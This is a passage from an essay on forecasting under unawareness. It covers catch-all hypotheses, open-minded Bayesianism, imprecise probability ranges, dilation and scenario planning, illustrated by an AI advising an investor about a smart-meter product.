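An inspector whose only two hypotheses leave out contaminated strips has given contamination a probability of 0, and no number of positive tests will change that. An open-minded inspector also includes a catch-all hypothesis for everything unlisted. Its prior is τ, an unspecified number between 0 and 1, and each listed hypothesis gets the probability it would have had without the catch-all, multiplied by (1 − τ). The catch-all's likelihood is also unspecified. In effect, a set of probability assignments represents her beliefs, with one assignment for each choice of τ and the likelihood.

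When she thinks of the strips, she splits the catch-all:

τ (old) = prior of the new hypothesis + τ (new)

She gives the new hypothesis a prior as if it had been on the list from the start, then applies the five test results to it. The ratio between the probabilities of the two old hypotheses stays the same. If all three listed hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Among the listed hypotheses, the probability of a careless kitchen falls from over 99.9999% to about 0.03% with no new tests. The earlier figure was correct on the assumption that the list was complete, but its being so high was no evidence for that assumption.

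Carrying the unknown τ through every calculation is tedious, so Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest leaving it out most of the time. Until the inspector thinks of a new hypothesis, she can state all her probabilities on the assumption that the truth is on her list. When she does think of one, she brings back the catch-all so she can split it.

Under the rule, when the AI thinks of flat fees, it should reduce each old probability by the same proportion. If flat fees get 0.1, the probabilities of the rival, the recall and the chip supplier fall from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. The rule doesn't determine how much flat fees should get, which Wenmackers and Romeijn leave to considerations outside the theory.

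Several philosophers, including Steele and Stefánsson, reject Reverse Bayesianism, the principle that a new idea must leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. For example, once the investor has thought of flat fees, it may also occur to her that other firms have thought of them and won't bother to launch a cheaper meter in a market that might disappear. The probability of a rival meter should then fall by a larger proportion than the probability of a recall. Keeping the ratios is a sensible default when the new idea has no bearing on the old ones.

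Wenmackers and Romeijn admit that their theory yields only conditional beliefs. An AI using it can say how likely something is if the truth is on the list, but can't give an absolute probability for anything. They accept this limitation because it leaves room for new theories. An honest answer to the investor would then be "if one of these three ends the product, there is a 60% chance that it will be the rival". That is a good forecast as long as the condition is included.

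### Whether open-minded forecasters find the truth

If the true hypothesis is on a standard Bayesian's list from the start with a probability above 0, then with probability 1 the Bayesian's predictions approach the true probabilities as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether open-minded forecasters have the same guarantee once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis. They found that the guarantee holds if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, but that none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions of open-minded Bayesianism provides it if new ones can keep arriving forever.

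To see how it can fail, suppose a machine prints a 1 nine times out of ten and a 0 otherwise, and a forecaster already has the correct hypothesis on the list. From time to time someone proposes a new hypothesis that the next digit is certain to be 0, and the forecaster gives it a probability of 15%. Each time, the forecaster's probability for a 0 is at least 15%, when it should be 10%. If these proposals never stop, the forecaster's probability for a 0 never settles at 10%.

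Limiting the total prior available to new hypotheses is not a sufficient remedy, because someone who has already seen the data can invent a hypothesis that fits perfectly. After only ten digits, such a hypothesis typically needs a prior of about 1 in 200 to end up with a probability above 10%, and the longer the record, the smaller the prior it needs. Earman had worried that repeatedly taking probability from the catch-all would leave later theories with too little to compete, but Sterkenburg and de Heide think the greater danger is that new theories get too much.

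Their solution is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting data that came in before anyone proposed it. They treat it as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the forecaster did, so it starts with only the prior probability taken from the catch-all. With this restriction and a limited reserve of prior probability, they proved that the forecaster's probabilities for the next outcome converge on the true ones once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. They suspect the same holds for predictions about the whole future, but have not proved it.

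The restriction has a drawback, as the restaurant example shows. The five positive tests no longer count in favour of contaminated strips, because the inspector thought of the strips afterwards. Each further positive result makes contaminated strips five times as probable relative to a careless kitchen, so she needs positive results from another five dishes to get back to 3,125 to 1. That seems excessive for an inspector with one fairly obvious idea, but much more reasonable for a language model, which can produce a dozen neat explanations of last month's sales in a few seconds, all of them fitting perfectly.

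Convergence gives little support to either version of the theory when the question is about a single event. The theorem describes an endless sequence of outcomes, in which bad early forecasts stop mattering, but the meter can fail only once.

### Whether catch-alls are defective

Many philosophers have concluded from the likelihood problem that a catch-all isn't a proper hypothesis and shouldn't have a credence. But in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, De Canson (2024) thinks standard Bayesianism can handle awareness growth by using catch-alls with ordinary probabilities. Awareness growth means starting to consider a possibility one was previously unaware of, as the AI does with flat fees.

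The argument against catch-alls is roughly that nobody knows what a catch-all contains, so nobody can tell how it relates to the evidence, and so nobody has any basis for giving it a probability. De Canson disputes the middle step with the example of a person who receives a wrapped book from a friend. The recipient thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. But she knows that her friend loves experimental literature and would find either too ordinary, so she can be fairly confident that the book is something else, even though she has no idea what.

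The catch-all can even be the easiest of the three to judge. The friend may never have mentioned novels or poems, leaving her no way to choose between them. Listed hypotheses can also be obscure to the person considering them. Someone who knows no physics may hear that the leading candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, but they will understand those two no better than "neither". If obscure hypotheses could not have probabilities, many listed ones could not have them either.

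De Canson also argues that standard Bayesians must include catch-alls, because their rules require anyone who has a credence in a statement to have one in its denial. Someone who considers "a novel or poems" must therefore also consider "neither a novel nor poems", whether or not she expects to learn about other kinds of book. When she hears of short stories, she divides "neither" into "short stories" and "something else", much as she might divide "poems" into verse and prose poems. On this account, becoming aware of something new means drawing a finer distinction within a space of possibilities that was already complete.

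This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nobody can say anything about the unlisted, but it doesn't add a number to the table of sales figures. The woman with the book happens to know something that bears on "neither" as a whole, and the investor would need similar knowledge. If the investor knew, for example, that most problems peculiar to one electricity company's area come from the company itself, she would have a reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.001. De Canson shows that the AI is allowed to have a probability for the catch-all, but without such knowledge it has very little to base one on.

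### Evidence that something is missing

We can learn about the possibilities a list leaves out by looking at what past lists missed. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they had because they failed to think of serious alternatives that later scientists proposed. He infers that today's fundamental theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

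Ruhmkorff argues in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* that if an unlisted theory at least as plausible as the best listed one probably exists, the catch-all for unlisted theories should have at least about the same probability as the best theory. Suppose both have 0.4 and the other listed theories share 0.2. Evidence that rules out those other theories, and doesn't count against the catch-all, raises the best theory to only 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4), or one half. Finding one of the missing theories may not help, because there could be more, and it could even be a reason to make the catch-all bigger.

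But Ruhmkorff doesn't think the historical record supports Stanford's premise. At most, it shows that people are bad at noticing alternatives when there are some to notice, not that there are some in a given case. It is also unclear how far each failure generalises. Nineteenth-century biologists missed plausible theories of heredity, but modern genetics is so different from their work that we may learn little about it from their failure.

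Forecasters can address the first of these points better than historians can. They could collect a few hundred old forecasts that listed possible causes and count how often the actual cause was missing. This would measure directly how often such lists fail, without inferring it from human weakness. The second difficulty would remain, because someone would have to decide which old forecasts resemble the one about the meter.

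Ruhmkorff suggests, however, that scientists might one day have good reason to believe they had exhausted the plausible alternatives, if their theories stayed stable for a long time while well-funded people tried hard to replace them. That evidence may take generations to arrive. Ruhmkorff tentatively concludes that in the meantime scientists may reasonably adopt a range of attitudes to the catch-all, partly because some of them will work better if they believe in their theories. This reason doesn't carry over very well to advice, because the investor gains nothing from an AI that is optimistic that its list is complete.

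Rowbottom makes a case against confidence that doesn't depend on the historical record. A theory has a high probability given the evidence only if the evidence would be sufficiently improbable were the theory false, and that depends on alternatives nobody has considered. Scientists can show that a theory does better than its known rivals, but that doesn't obviously mean it is close to the truth. So anyone who claims that a theory is probably true must give a reason for thinking that no serious alternative is missing, and critics don't have to show that one exists. In the meter case, the AI therefore can't defend "60% for the rival" merely by showing that the rival is more likely than a recall.

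Rowbottom also gives reasons to worry about the comparisons, which seemed reliable in the table. People may not have worked out what a listed theory predicts. Newton's mechanics was more than a century old before its predictive power became clear, because physicists first had to invent suitable mathematical models. The same can happen with the explanation that there is a cheaper rival. If the AI hasn't realised that the rival sells only through one electricity company's website, 0.01 is far too low and the two listed explanations were never equal.

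A discovery can also change how people interpret evidence they already have. Rowbottom imagines a world where rabbits died out in ancient times and nobody has heard of them. In 1850, archaeologists find what look to them like pictures of ducks all over the temples of a lost civilisation, and conclude that it worshipped ducks. When someone digs up the remains of a rabbit, a young archaeologist realises that the pictures may have been of rabbits.

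Criminal courts have to deal with missing alternatives all the time, and they can't wait generations for an answer. Jellema argues that judges and jurors can often assess whether a plausible explanation is missing, even when they can't assess what difference it would make. Four kinds of evidence bear on the first question:

- The quality of the investigation. Police who looked at only one suspect have probably missed more than police who searched with an open mind.
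- The quality of the explanations on offer. If both the prosecution's story and the defence's story have holes in them, the true story may be a third one.
- The quality of the evidence. A body in a forest with no witnesses and no fingerprints leaves room for almost anything, though a mass of poor evidence can also hide what happened.
- The difficulty of the case. Investigators miss more in complicated cases, and in disturbing ones that bias them.

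How carefully someone investigates doesn't by itself determine whether they are justified in thinking that no important explanation is missing. Jellema describes a lazy detective who arrives at a jewellery shop to find that the staff have caught the robber, that he has confessed and that a camera has filmed him. She takes some sloppy statements and leaves, but she is still justified in thinking that no important explanation is missing. A hard-working detective with a murder, a plausible suspect and conflicting testimony may not be justified in thinking this, even if she has tried her best to find another explanation.

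Jellema uses these signs to judge whether the court's list of explanations is complete, rather than to set a prior for the catch-all. If the court has good reason to suspect that a plausible innocent explanation is missing, it can't treat the list as complete, so it can't find the defendant guilty beyond reasonable doubt. This is in effect a rule for when to decline, and it suits a court because a court can acquit without saying how likely guilt is. The investor has no such default, because going without insurance is also a decision about the risk.

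The four signs are still useful for judging the AI's list of causes. The AI made the list in one pass, with little evidence about how such products end, on a question where almost anything could happen. Sales then fell in a way that neither explanation in the table fitted, which was another sign. These are good reasons to go through the list again and to give the catch-all a large probability, but they don't determine whether that probability should be 0.3 or 0.7.

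### Counting what nobody has seen

In some circumstances the probability of something new can be calculated from data. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes during the war. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies in a wood and sorts them by species. Some species turn up many times, and 12 turn up exactly once. Good-Turing estimation puts the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught at about

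(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of draws) = 12 / 100 = 12%

If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are each the only one of their species in the sample, the next butterfly has about a 12% chance of belonging to a species she hasn't caught. If the order of the catches doesn't matter, any of the 100 was equally likely to be the last. The last butterfly was new to her if, and only if, it was one of those 12, so it had about a 12% chance of being new, and the chance for the next one should be much the same. With only 100 catches, the estimate could easily be off by several percentage points, but it requires no guess about how many species live in the wood.

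The investor could try this with household gadgets. If 12 of the causes in her records of 100 discontinued products appeared only once, she could put about 0.12 on the next product ending from a cause not in the records. This would give the catch-all a prior based on some data, but it wouldn't supply P(E|catch-all), just as the naturalist can know how often new species turn up without knowing what they look like.

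The method assumes independent draws from the same unchanging population, or at least that the order of the draws carries no information. A naturalist who walks into a different wood can't use the 12%. The products in the investor's records ended under older tariffs and older technology, so the next one may come from a different population. If electricity companies are all reconsidering their prices at once, an estimate of the chance of something new based on old records will be too low.

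It also assumes a settled way of sorting things into kinds. Biologists mostly agree about what counts as a species of butterfly, but there is no standard list of the ways a product can end. If we sort the 100 cases coarsely, into "lost customers" and "couldn't make it any more", probably no kind appears only once, and the estimate is 0. If we describe each case in full detail, all 100 are unique and the estimate is 100 / 100, which means the next product is certain to end in a way that nobody has seen before. That is true at that level of detail, but it doesn't help the investor decide whether to buy the insurance.

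## The case for giving a range

Suppose that sensible ways of sorting the investor's records, neither too coarse nor too detailed, give probabilities between 0.1 and 0.8 for a new kind of failure, and the AI has no reason to prefer any of them. It could pick a number in the middle or tell the investor that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.8. People who defend ranges think that evidence often narrows a probability to a range but not to a single number, and that a forecaster should then report only that range.

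### What a range asserts

The range comes from a set of probability functions, each of which gives every event in the hypothesis space a single number and obeys the usual rules of probability. An event's lower probability is the lowest number any function in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. When evidence arrives, each function is updated separately by Bayes' theorem, and any function that gave the evidence a probability of 0 is dropped. The new range runs from the lowest updated probability to the highest.

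A credence of 0.45, the midpoint of the AI's range, commits a forecaster to much more than the range does. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an unlisted cause ends the meter. Someone with a credence of 0.45 will buy it for 44 cents and sell it for 46. Someone with the range will buy it for less than 10 cents and sell it for more than 80, but has no preference at the prices in between. This is different from indifference, because a one-cent discount would persuade someone indifferent at 45 cents to buy, but would make no difference to someone who can't compare buying with not buying.

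Giving a range of 0.1 to 0.8 implies that the evidence provides no basis for weighting the figures within it. The range doesn't mean that every figure is equally likely, because the forecaster could then average them and give 0.45 instead.

Precise probabilities for two events can also lead to a range for the probability of both. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.6 that a cheaper rival launches next year and 0.7 that chip prices rise, but knows nothing about how the two are related. The probability of both is at most 0.6, and at least 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3, because the two events have to overlap by at least that much. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.42, which is correct only if the events are independent, and the AI has no evidence that they are.

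A range from 0 to 1 is a numerical way of declining. It rules nothing out, and someone who holds it has no reason to buy the ticket at any price above zero or to sell it for less than the full dollar. But it doesn't give the reason for declining. A set of probability functions can also contain information that its ranges don't show. For example, the open-minded food inspector's catch-all could have any prior, but every function in her set gave the same ratio between a careful kitchen and a careless one.

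Ranges can explain some choices that no single probability can. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse. With a set of probability functions, red has a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue has anything from 0 to 2/3, so both preferences come from favouring the bet with known odds. This is only modest support for ranges, because the pattern is less common in some experiments than people used to think, and bettors may just suspect that whoever filled the urn is trying to cheat them.

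*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) cites a general result about Dutch books for people who have separate buying and selling prices for bets. They avoid every guaranteed loss and accept every guaranteed gain exactly when their highest buying prices are the lower probabilities of some set of probability functions.

An obvious objection is that 0.1 and 0.8 are too exact. The question of why a credence should be 0.75 and not 0.75001 also applies to the endpoints of a range, and giving a range for each endpoint only moves the difficulty. According to the encyclopedia, a forecaster should add only as much complexity as the problem needs, just as someone calculating the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus. That seems fair as long as nothing important depends on the exact endpoints.

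### Ranges that never narrow

Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.1 to 0.8 that the chip supplier is close to bankruptcy. It then reads that the supplier has missed a payment, which is nine times as likely if the supplier is close to bankruptcy than if it is not. Each probability q in the range becomes 9q / (1 + 8q), so the range moves up and narrows, as it should, to between 0.5 and about 0.97.

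If the range had been 0 to 1, the same news would not have changed it, and neither would ten more missed payments. A probability that starts at 0 stays at 0, one that starts at 1 stays at 1, and every value in between can be reached by updating some starting probability in the range. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Isaac Levi had noticed it by 1980.

Bradley thinks this is the right result for someone completely ignorant. The set of all probability functions includes some odd ones, such as a function that assigns tails a probability near 1 on the next toss after a coin lands heads. Someone who can't rule those out has no basis for learning from the coin.

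The problem is harder to accept when every member of the set learns sensibly. Bradley considers a coin of unknown bias and functions that, after h heads in n tosses, give the next toss a probability of heads of

(γλ + h) / (λ + n)

Here γ is the function's starting probability, and λ measures how little that probability changes with new evidence, roughly as if it were already based on λ tosses. Suppose the coin lands heads 80 times in 100. If λ is 2 for every member and γ can be anything between 0 and 1, the range shrinks to between 0.78 and 0.80. But a member with γ = 0.01 and λ = 1,000,000 is still at about 0.01. If λ has no upper limit, the set always contains members whose probabilities have barely changed, so the range stays at 0 to 1 even though each member would approach the true probability with enough tosses.

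Limiting λ solves this, but the limit is an assumption about how quickly to learn, and it doesn't come from the tosses. Another proposal is to discard members that gave the evidence an extremely low probability, though according to the encyclopedia nobody has worked out the details. Either way, a forecaster whose range is 0 to 1 needs an assumption as well as evidence to narrow it. An AI that gives the investor this range should say which assumption would help, such as that electricity companies copy phone companies about as often as water companies do. Otherwise the investor may keep collecting evidence that can't change the answer.

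### Ranges that get wider

New evidence can also widen a range, which is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White based a puzzle on this in 2010, and the puzzle can be adapted to the meter. Suppose the product has failed and an accountant knows whether the cause was on the AI's list. She paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes the true word, "listed" or "unlisted", on the heads side and the false word on the tails side. She tosses the coin in front of the AI, and it lands with "unlisted" facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

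Each member of the AI's set gives an unlisted cause some probability p. The word "unlisted" faces up if the cause was unlisted and the coin landed heads, which has probability p/2, or if the cause was listed and the coin landed tails, which has probability (1 − p)/2. These add up to 1/2, so the probability of heads given "unlisted" is (p/2) / (1/2) = p. If "listed" had faced up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − p.

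| Probability of an unlisted cause | Heads, if "unlisted" faces up | Heads, if "listed" faces up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Before the toss, every member gave heads a probability of 1/2. Afterwards, the range for heads is 0.1 to 0.8 if "unlisted" faces up and 0.2 to 0.9 if "listed" does. So the AI knows in advance that looking at the coin will make it less sure about a fair toss, whatever it sees. If its range for an unlisted cause had been 0 to 1, the range for heads would have become 0 to 1 either way. The AI would then know before the toss exactly which range it would end up with, and it's hard to say why it shouldn't adopt that range immediately. But doing so would mean ignoring the one thing it knows for certain, that the coin is fair.

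One reply is that looking at the coin gives the AI information that the range for heads doesn't show by itself, so the two results differ even when their ranges match. Every member assigns heads the same probability as an unlisted cause if "unlisted" faces up, and the same probability as a listed cause if "listed" does. An AI that later learned the cause could then tell how the coin had landed, but the same cause would mean heads after one result and tails after the other.

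Pedersen and Wheeler argue in *Demystifying Dilation* that dilation is much less mysterious than critics think. It can happen only if the set leaves open some connection between the two events. In the table, seeing "unlisted" counts in favour of heads for the member at 0.8 and against heads for the member at 0.1. If every member treated the events as independent, the range would not change. Their clearest example is a fair coin tossed twice, where the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Someone who sees the second toss land heads should become unsure about the first, because for all they know the tosses always match or always differ.

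Pedersen and Wheeler are less sure about cases like White's. In their version, somebody tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias out of sight and announces whether the two match. They show that a consistent model can keep the fair coin at 1/2 after the announcement, because when beliefs are sets of probabilities, the announcement can be irrelevant to the fair coin even though seeing the fair coin would be relevant to the announcement. They add that a person who bets at even odds on the matched tosses, and guesses by flipping another fair coin, has an expected loss of zero whatever the bias.

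The betting argument seems weak. Pedersen and Wheeler acknowledge that guessing at random also protects the bettor in the example with the unknown connection, yet they think the range in that example should widen. So the safety of the bets can't be the reason for keeping 1/2 in one case and not in the other. Their more modest conclusion, that one should check whether the set includes everything the forecaster knows about how the events are connected before blaming the theory for a strange result, is better supported.

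Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that giving up ranges wouldn't solve the problem. They consider someone who has no numerical probabilities and only makes comparisons, such as "heads is at least as likely as tails". One coin is fair. The other has a black side and a grey side, and its bias is unknown. The person judges heads and tails equally likely but makes no comparison between black and grey. Someone then tosses both coins and reports that the fair one landed heads if and only if the other landed black.

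If the person still thinks heads and tails are equally likely, "heads and black" must have been as likely as "tails and grey" all along, because those are the only two results left. Adding "heads and grey" to both sides shows that heads is as likely as grey, and adding "tails and black" instead shows that black is as likely as tails. Since heads and tails are equally likely, so are black and grey, which the person had declined to compare. To keep declining, they have to give up their opinion about the fair coin. The same happens if the report links heads with grey.

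Eva and Stern see three ways out, all uncomfortable. A person can stop matching their opinions to known chances, stop suspending judgement when they have no evidence, or stop deferring to what they know they will think once they are better informed. Eva and Stern don't choose, but note that only the last option always preserves the difference between a fair coin and a mysterious one. They also suggest softening that option by still deferring to a future self who has reached a judgement, but not to one who has lost one.

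An AI that refuses to compare a listed cause with an unlisted one, and gives no numbers for either, faces dilation just as an AI that gives a range does. Dilation is therefore a poor reason to prefer silence to a range. Someone who always gives a precise number avoids dilation, but only by treating the mysterious coin as if its bias were known.

### Acting on a range

A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. If the insurer charges $90 for a $1,000 policy against an unlisted cause, a risk-neutral investor with the range 0.1 to 0.8 should buy it, because the expected payout is at least $100. At $300, buying is worthwhile at some probabilities in the range but not at others, so the investor needs a further rule to decide.

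Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no such rule would work. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, somebody offers two bets, one after the other. With the meter, the first bet is on the list. It loses $10 if an unlisted cause ends the product and wins $15 otherwise. The second bet is against the list, and it wins $15 if the cause is unlisted and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both bets gains $5 whatever happens. If p is the probability of an unlisted cause, the bet on the list has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, and the bet against it has 25p − 10.

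| Choice | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only the bet on the list | $12.50 | $2.50 | −$5 |
| Only the bet against the list | −$7.50 | $2.50 | $10 |
| Take both | $5 | $5 | $5 |

There are three main rules for choosing with a range:

- The worst-case rule looks at the lowest expected value that any member gives each option, and picks the option where this is highest.
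- Maximality allows any option unless some other option is better according to every member.
- E-admissibility, which comes from Levi, allows an option only if at least one member thinks it the best available.

If the investor decides on both bets at once by picking a row of the table, no rule allows her to refuse both. The worst-case rule requires her to take both. Maximality and E-admissibility allow her to take both or either one alone.

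If the bets arrive separately and she applies the worst-case rule to each by itself, she refuses the bet on the list because its worst expected value is −$5, and then refuses the other because its worst is −$7.50. She has turned down a certain $5. She can avoid this by looking ahead. If she takes the first bet, she will also take the second, since it turns a worst case of −$5 into a sure gain of $5. If she refuses the first, she will refuse the second too and end up with nothing, so she takes both.

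Looking ahead doesn't rule out refusing both bets under maximality or E-admissibility. Members above 0.6 support refusing the bet on the list, and members below 0.4 support refusing the bet against it, so the rules allow each refusal when it comes up, even though no single member supports both.

Elga concluded that credences should be precise. Critics soon pointed out that at least one kind of rule for ranges forbids refusing both bets, and he acknowledged this in an erratum. According to the encyclopedia, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a rule can be legitimate even if it permits refusing both. They also argue that if Elga's argument worked, it would show that any two goods can be compared, since anyone who can't compare two careers or two friendships can make a similar pair of choices. Pedersen and Wheeler add that Elga treats a series of choices as a single choice of a whole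 plan, which is valid for precise probabilities but not for sets of probabilities.

Bradley and Steele seem right that the investor needn't have made a mistake at either step. When the second bet arrives, the sure $5 is already out of reach, and she can choose only between nothing and a bet that might be good or bad. Still, she would have done better to consider the bets together, and an adviser that could see both should tell her so. A language model that answers each question in a new conversation can't see both, so Elga's example is a practical problem for it, even if it doesn't refute the philosophical case for ranges.

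The worst-case rule has its own drawbacks, one of which is that it can lead an investor to pay to avoid free information. In the example of the accountant's coin, suppose someone will offer the investor a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before she looks at the coin, heads has a probability of 1/2 and the bet is worth $2.50. After she looks, its worst expected value is either −$7.50 or −$5, so she will refuse it. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $2.50 to keep the coin covered, which is odd for a cautious investor. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information is worth having for someone with precise probabilities.

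Maximality and E-admissibility can also disagree. Suppose the investor may choose only one of the two bets or a sure $2. At least one member values the bet on the list at $2 or less, and at least one values the bet against it at $2 or less, so maximality allows the $2. But every member values at least one of the bets at $2.50 or more, so E-admissibility rules the $2 out. She could also toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, which is worth exactly $2.50 according to every member, so all of them prefer it to the $2.

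### Unawareness and incomparable actions

Anthony DiGiovanni applies this reasoning to all the consequences of people's actions. His series of posts *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025) is mainly for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Suppose one of them is deciding whether to give to a malaria charity. The effects over the next few years are fairly clear, but the gift will also affect who is born, what they invent and how they treat animals, for as long as there is anyone to affect. Nobody has thought of most of these consequences, and they could easily outweigh the ones people have thought of.

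DiGiovanni (2026) breaks the argument into three premises in a later summary, *Cluelessness*. The normative premise is that an impartial altruist is justified in preferring one action to another only if they expect, in some sense, that an idealised version of themselves who could add up all the consequences would find it better. The conceptual premise is that people can't say what this idealised self would find if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse. The empirical premise is that their understanding is that coarse. Together, these imply that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other. In terms of ranges, the total value of each action could be anything from very bad to very good, and no action is better than another under every member of the set.

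DiGiovanni rejects the common first reaction that the unknown effects cancel out because they are as likely to be good as bad. He argues that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is no reason to think them exactly balanced. This is the difference between the mysterious coin and the fair one, and anyone who accepts it for coins will find it hard to reject here. Greaves and MacAskill, whom he cites, deny the conceptual premise instead. They think unawareness challenges precise values no more deeply than ordinary uncertainty does, because people lack information in both cases and can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are weighing. De Canson's wrapped book is a reason not to overstate this difference, since its recipient could judge "something else" without specifying it. But she knew her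 friend's taste, and nobody has similar knowledge about the rest of history.

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held a competition for critiques of the argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports 76 entries and says that the three judges had not significantly changed their minds. One of the judges was DiGiovanni, so this isn't strong evidence that the critiques fail.

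Elliott Thornley, who won, made two objections. The first is that the normative premise is false, because a rule that strict can allow an action that isn't best under any member of the set, such as taking the $2. The second is that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. If tossing a coin between the bets is better than taking the $2 under every member, then at least one preference is justified. Thornley suggests ruling out options that aren't best under any member, where people can identify them, and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one member.

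One judge, in *Results*, thought the logic was neat but the support for the chosen action was very thin. At a probability of 0.1, the bet on the list is uniquely best, but at 0.8 its expected loss is $5. Similarly, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view of the future and terrible on another. This is a fair complaint about Thornley's advice on what to choose, but it doesn't refute his narrower point that "no preference is ever justified" is too strong a conclusion if people can identify even one option that is worse than another at every probability in the range.

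Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that under maximality a single dissenting member is enough to make two actions incomparable. He proposed degrees of preference. One could calculate the degree by dividing the difference between the midpoints of the two actions' ranges of expected value by the sum of their half-widths. The bet on the list runs from −$5 to $12.50, with a midpoint of $3.75, and the bet against it runs from −$7.50 to $10, with a midpoint of $1.25. Each half-width is $8.75, so the preference for the bet on the list is 2.5 / 17.5, or about 0.14. His proposal is best read as denying the normative premise, because it lets a partial preference justify an action.

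A judge replied that the edges of people's ranges are too fuzzy for this to help. The example supports this, because raising the upper end of the range from 0.8 to 0.9 makes both midpoints $2.50 and removes the preference. The exact ends of the range matter here, so we can't answer the complaint about exactness by saying that they make no practical difference.

The other second-place essay, by someone writing as Impartial Partially, also denies the normative premise. It defends a version of "bracketing", which means deciding by the consequences one isn't clueless about. Roughly, one asks how the choice would affect each person, sets aside everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the rest. A child who would otherwise catch malaria then counts in favour of the gift. A judge doubted that this would give clear guidance in practice, because the gift also seems good for some people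 in the far future and bad for others, and it's unclear how those effects balance.

Other critics deny the empirical premise. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) objects that it's unclear when understanding becomes too coarse to trust a best guess. DiGiovanni answers that this happens when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. That is a sensible test for smaller questions too. The decision about the $90 policy passes because every figure between 0.1 and 0.8 gives the same answer, but the decision about the $300 policy fails.

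West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. People may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them, and West argues that one can then estimate and bound how much unawareness is left. This account fits the investor, who might have thought of flat fees with another hour's work, much better than it fits Iceland's planners in 1904. The planners probably could not have worked out how much their power plant mattered for the climate by thinking longer about the facts they had.

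The simplest response is to ignore unawareness. If the argument is right, no action is better supported than any other, so people lose nothing by acting as if it were wrong. DiGiovanni replies that they might lose something, because they would still have reasons such as honesty and compassion, which might support a different action. It's also unclear what ignoring unawareness means in practice. It could mean sticking to malaria nets or acting on every speculative argument about the far future.

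One entry in the competition offered an example about a gambler as an answer to both points. A box holds 100 balls, each red or blue, and the gambler has seen 99 of them, all red. If she began by treating every possible arrangement of colours as equally likely, the last ball still has a 50% chance of being red, and nothing she saw could have changed that. If she began by favouring simple patterns, the chance is over 99%. She may have no evidence for either starting point, but only the second lets her learn from the balls she has seen, so she bets as if it were right. Similarly, an altruist could assume that most choices make a fairly small difference overall. Only solid evidence would then count for much, and speculative arguments about the far future would hardly matter.

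This denies the normative premise, since it allows people to choose on grounds other than what they expect an idealised self to find. It's reasonable advice about acting, especially for someone who has to do something anyway, but it works less well as advice about forecasting. The gambler adopted her starting point because it was useful, and its usefulness isn't evidence about the colour of the last ball. An AI in her position could bet on red, but it should still give anyone who asked for its probability the range from 0.5 to 0.99 and explain why it had bet at the top of that range.

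## The case for scenarios without probabilities

Giving even a wide probability range is a claim about how likely something is. Scenario planners prefer to avoid such claims and prepare for several futures at once. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) traces their method to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force founded after the Second World War. RAND's analysts first tried to calculate a nuclear strategy from a model. The model left out so many important variables that its solution was to send a fleet of ageing bombers with no bombs on board. There wasn't enough fissile material to arm them, and the aim was just to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so the analysts had no records to correct the model with. Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, suggested writing detailed accounts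 of imaginary crises to give officials "ersatz experience" as a substitute for the real kind.

### How planners build scenarios

Pierre Wack took the method into business in the 1970s, at the London headquarters of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Companies now use many versions of it, and a common one goes like this:

1. Choose the decision and how far ahead to look.
2. List the forces that will affect the outcome, and set aside those whose course is nearly settled.
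3. From the rest, pick the two that are most important and most uncertain.
4. Take the extreme values of both and combine them, which gives four possible worlds.
5. Assume that each world has come about, and work backwards to a story of how it happened.
6. Ask how the current plan would do in each world, and change it if it does badly.

Suppose the board of the meter company is deciding whether to expand. The number of households in the country is nearly settled. How electricity companies charge is not, and neither is whether a cheaper rival will appear. The extremes give four worlds:

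| | No cheaper rival | Cheaper rival |
|---|---|---|
| Households pay for every unit | The meter sells well | A price war |
| Households pay a flat fee | Few people want a meter | Few people want either meter |

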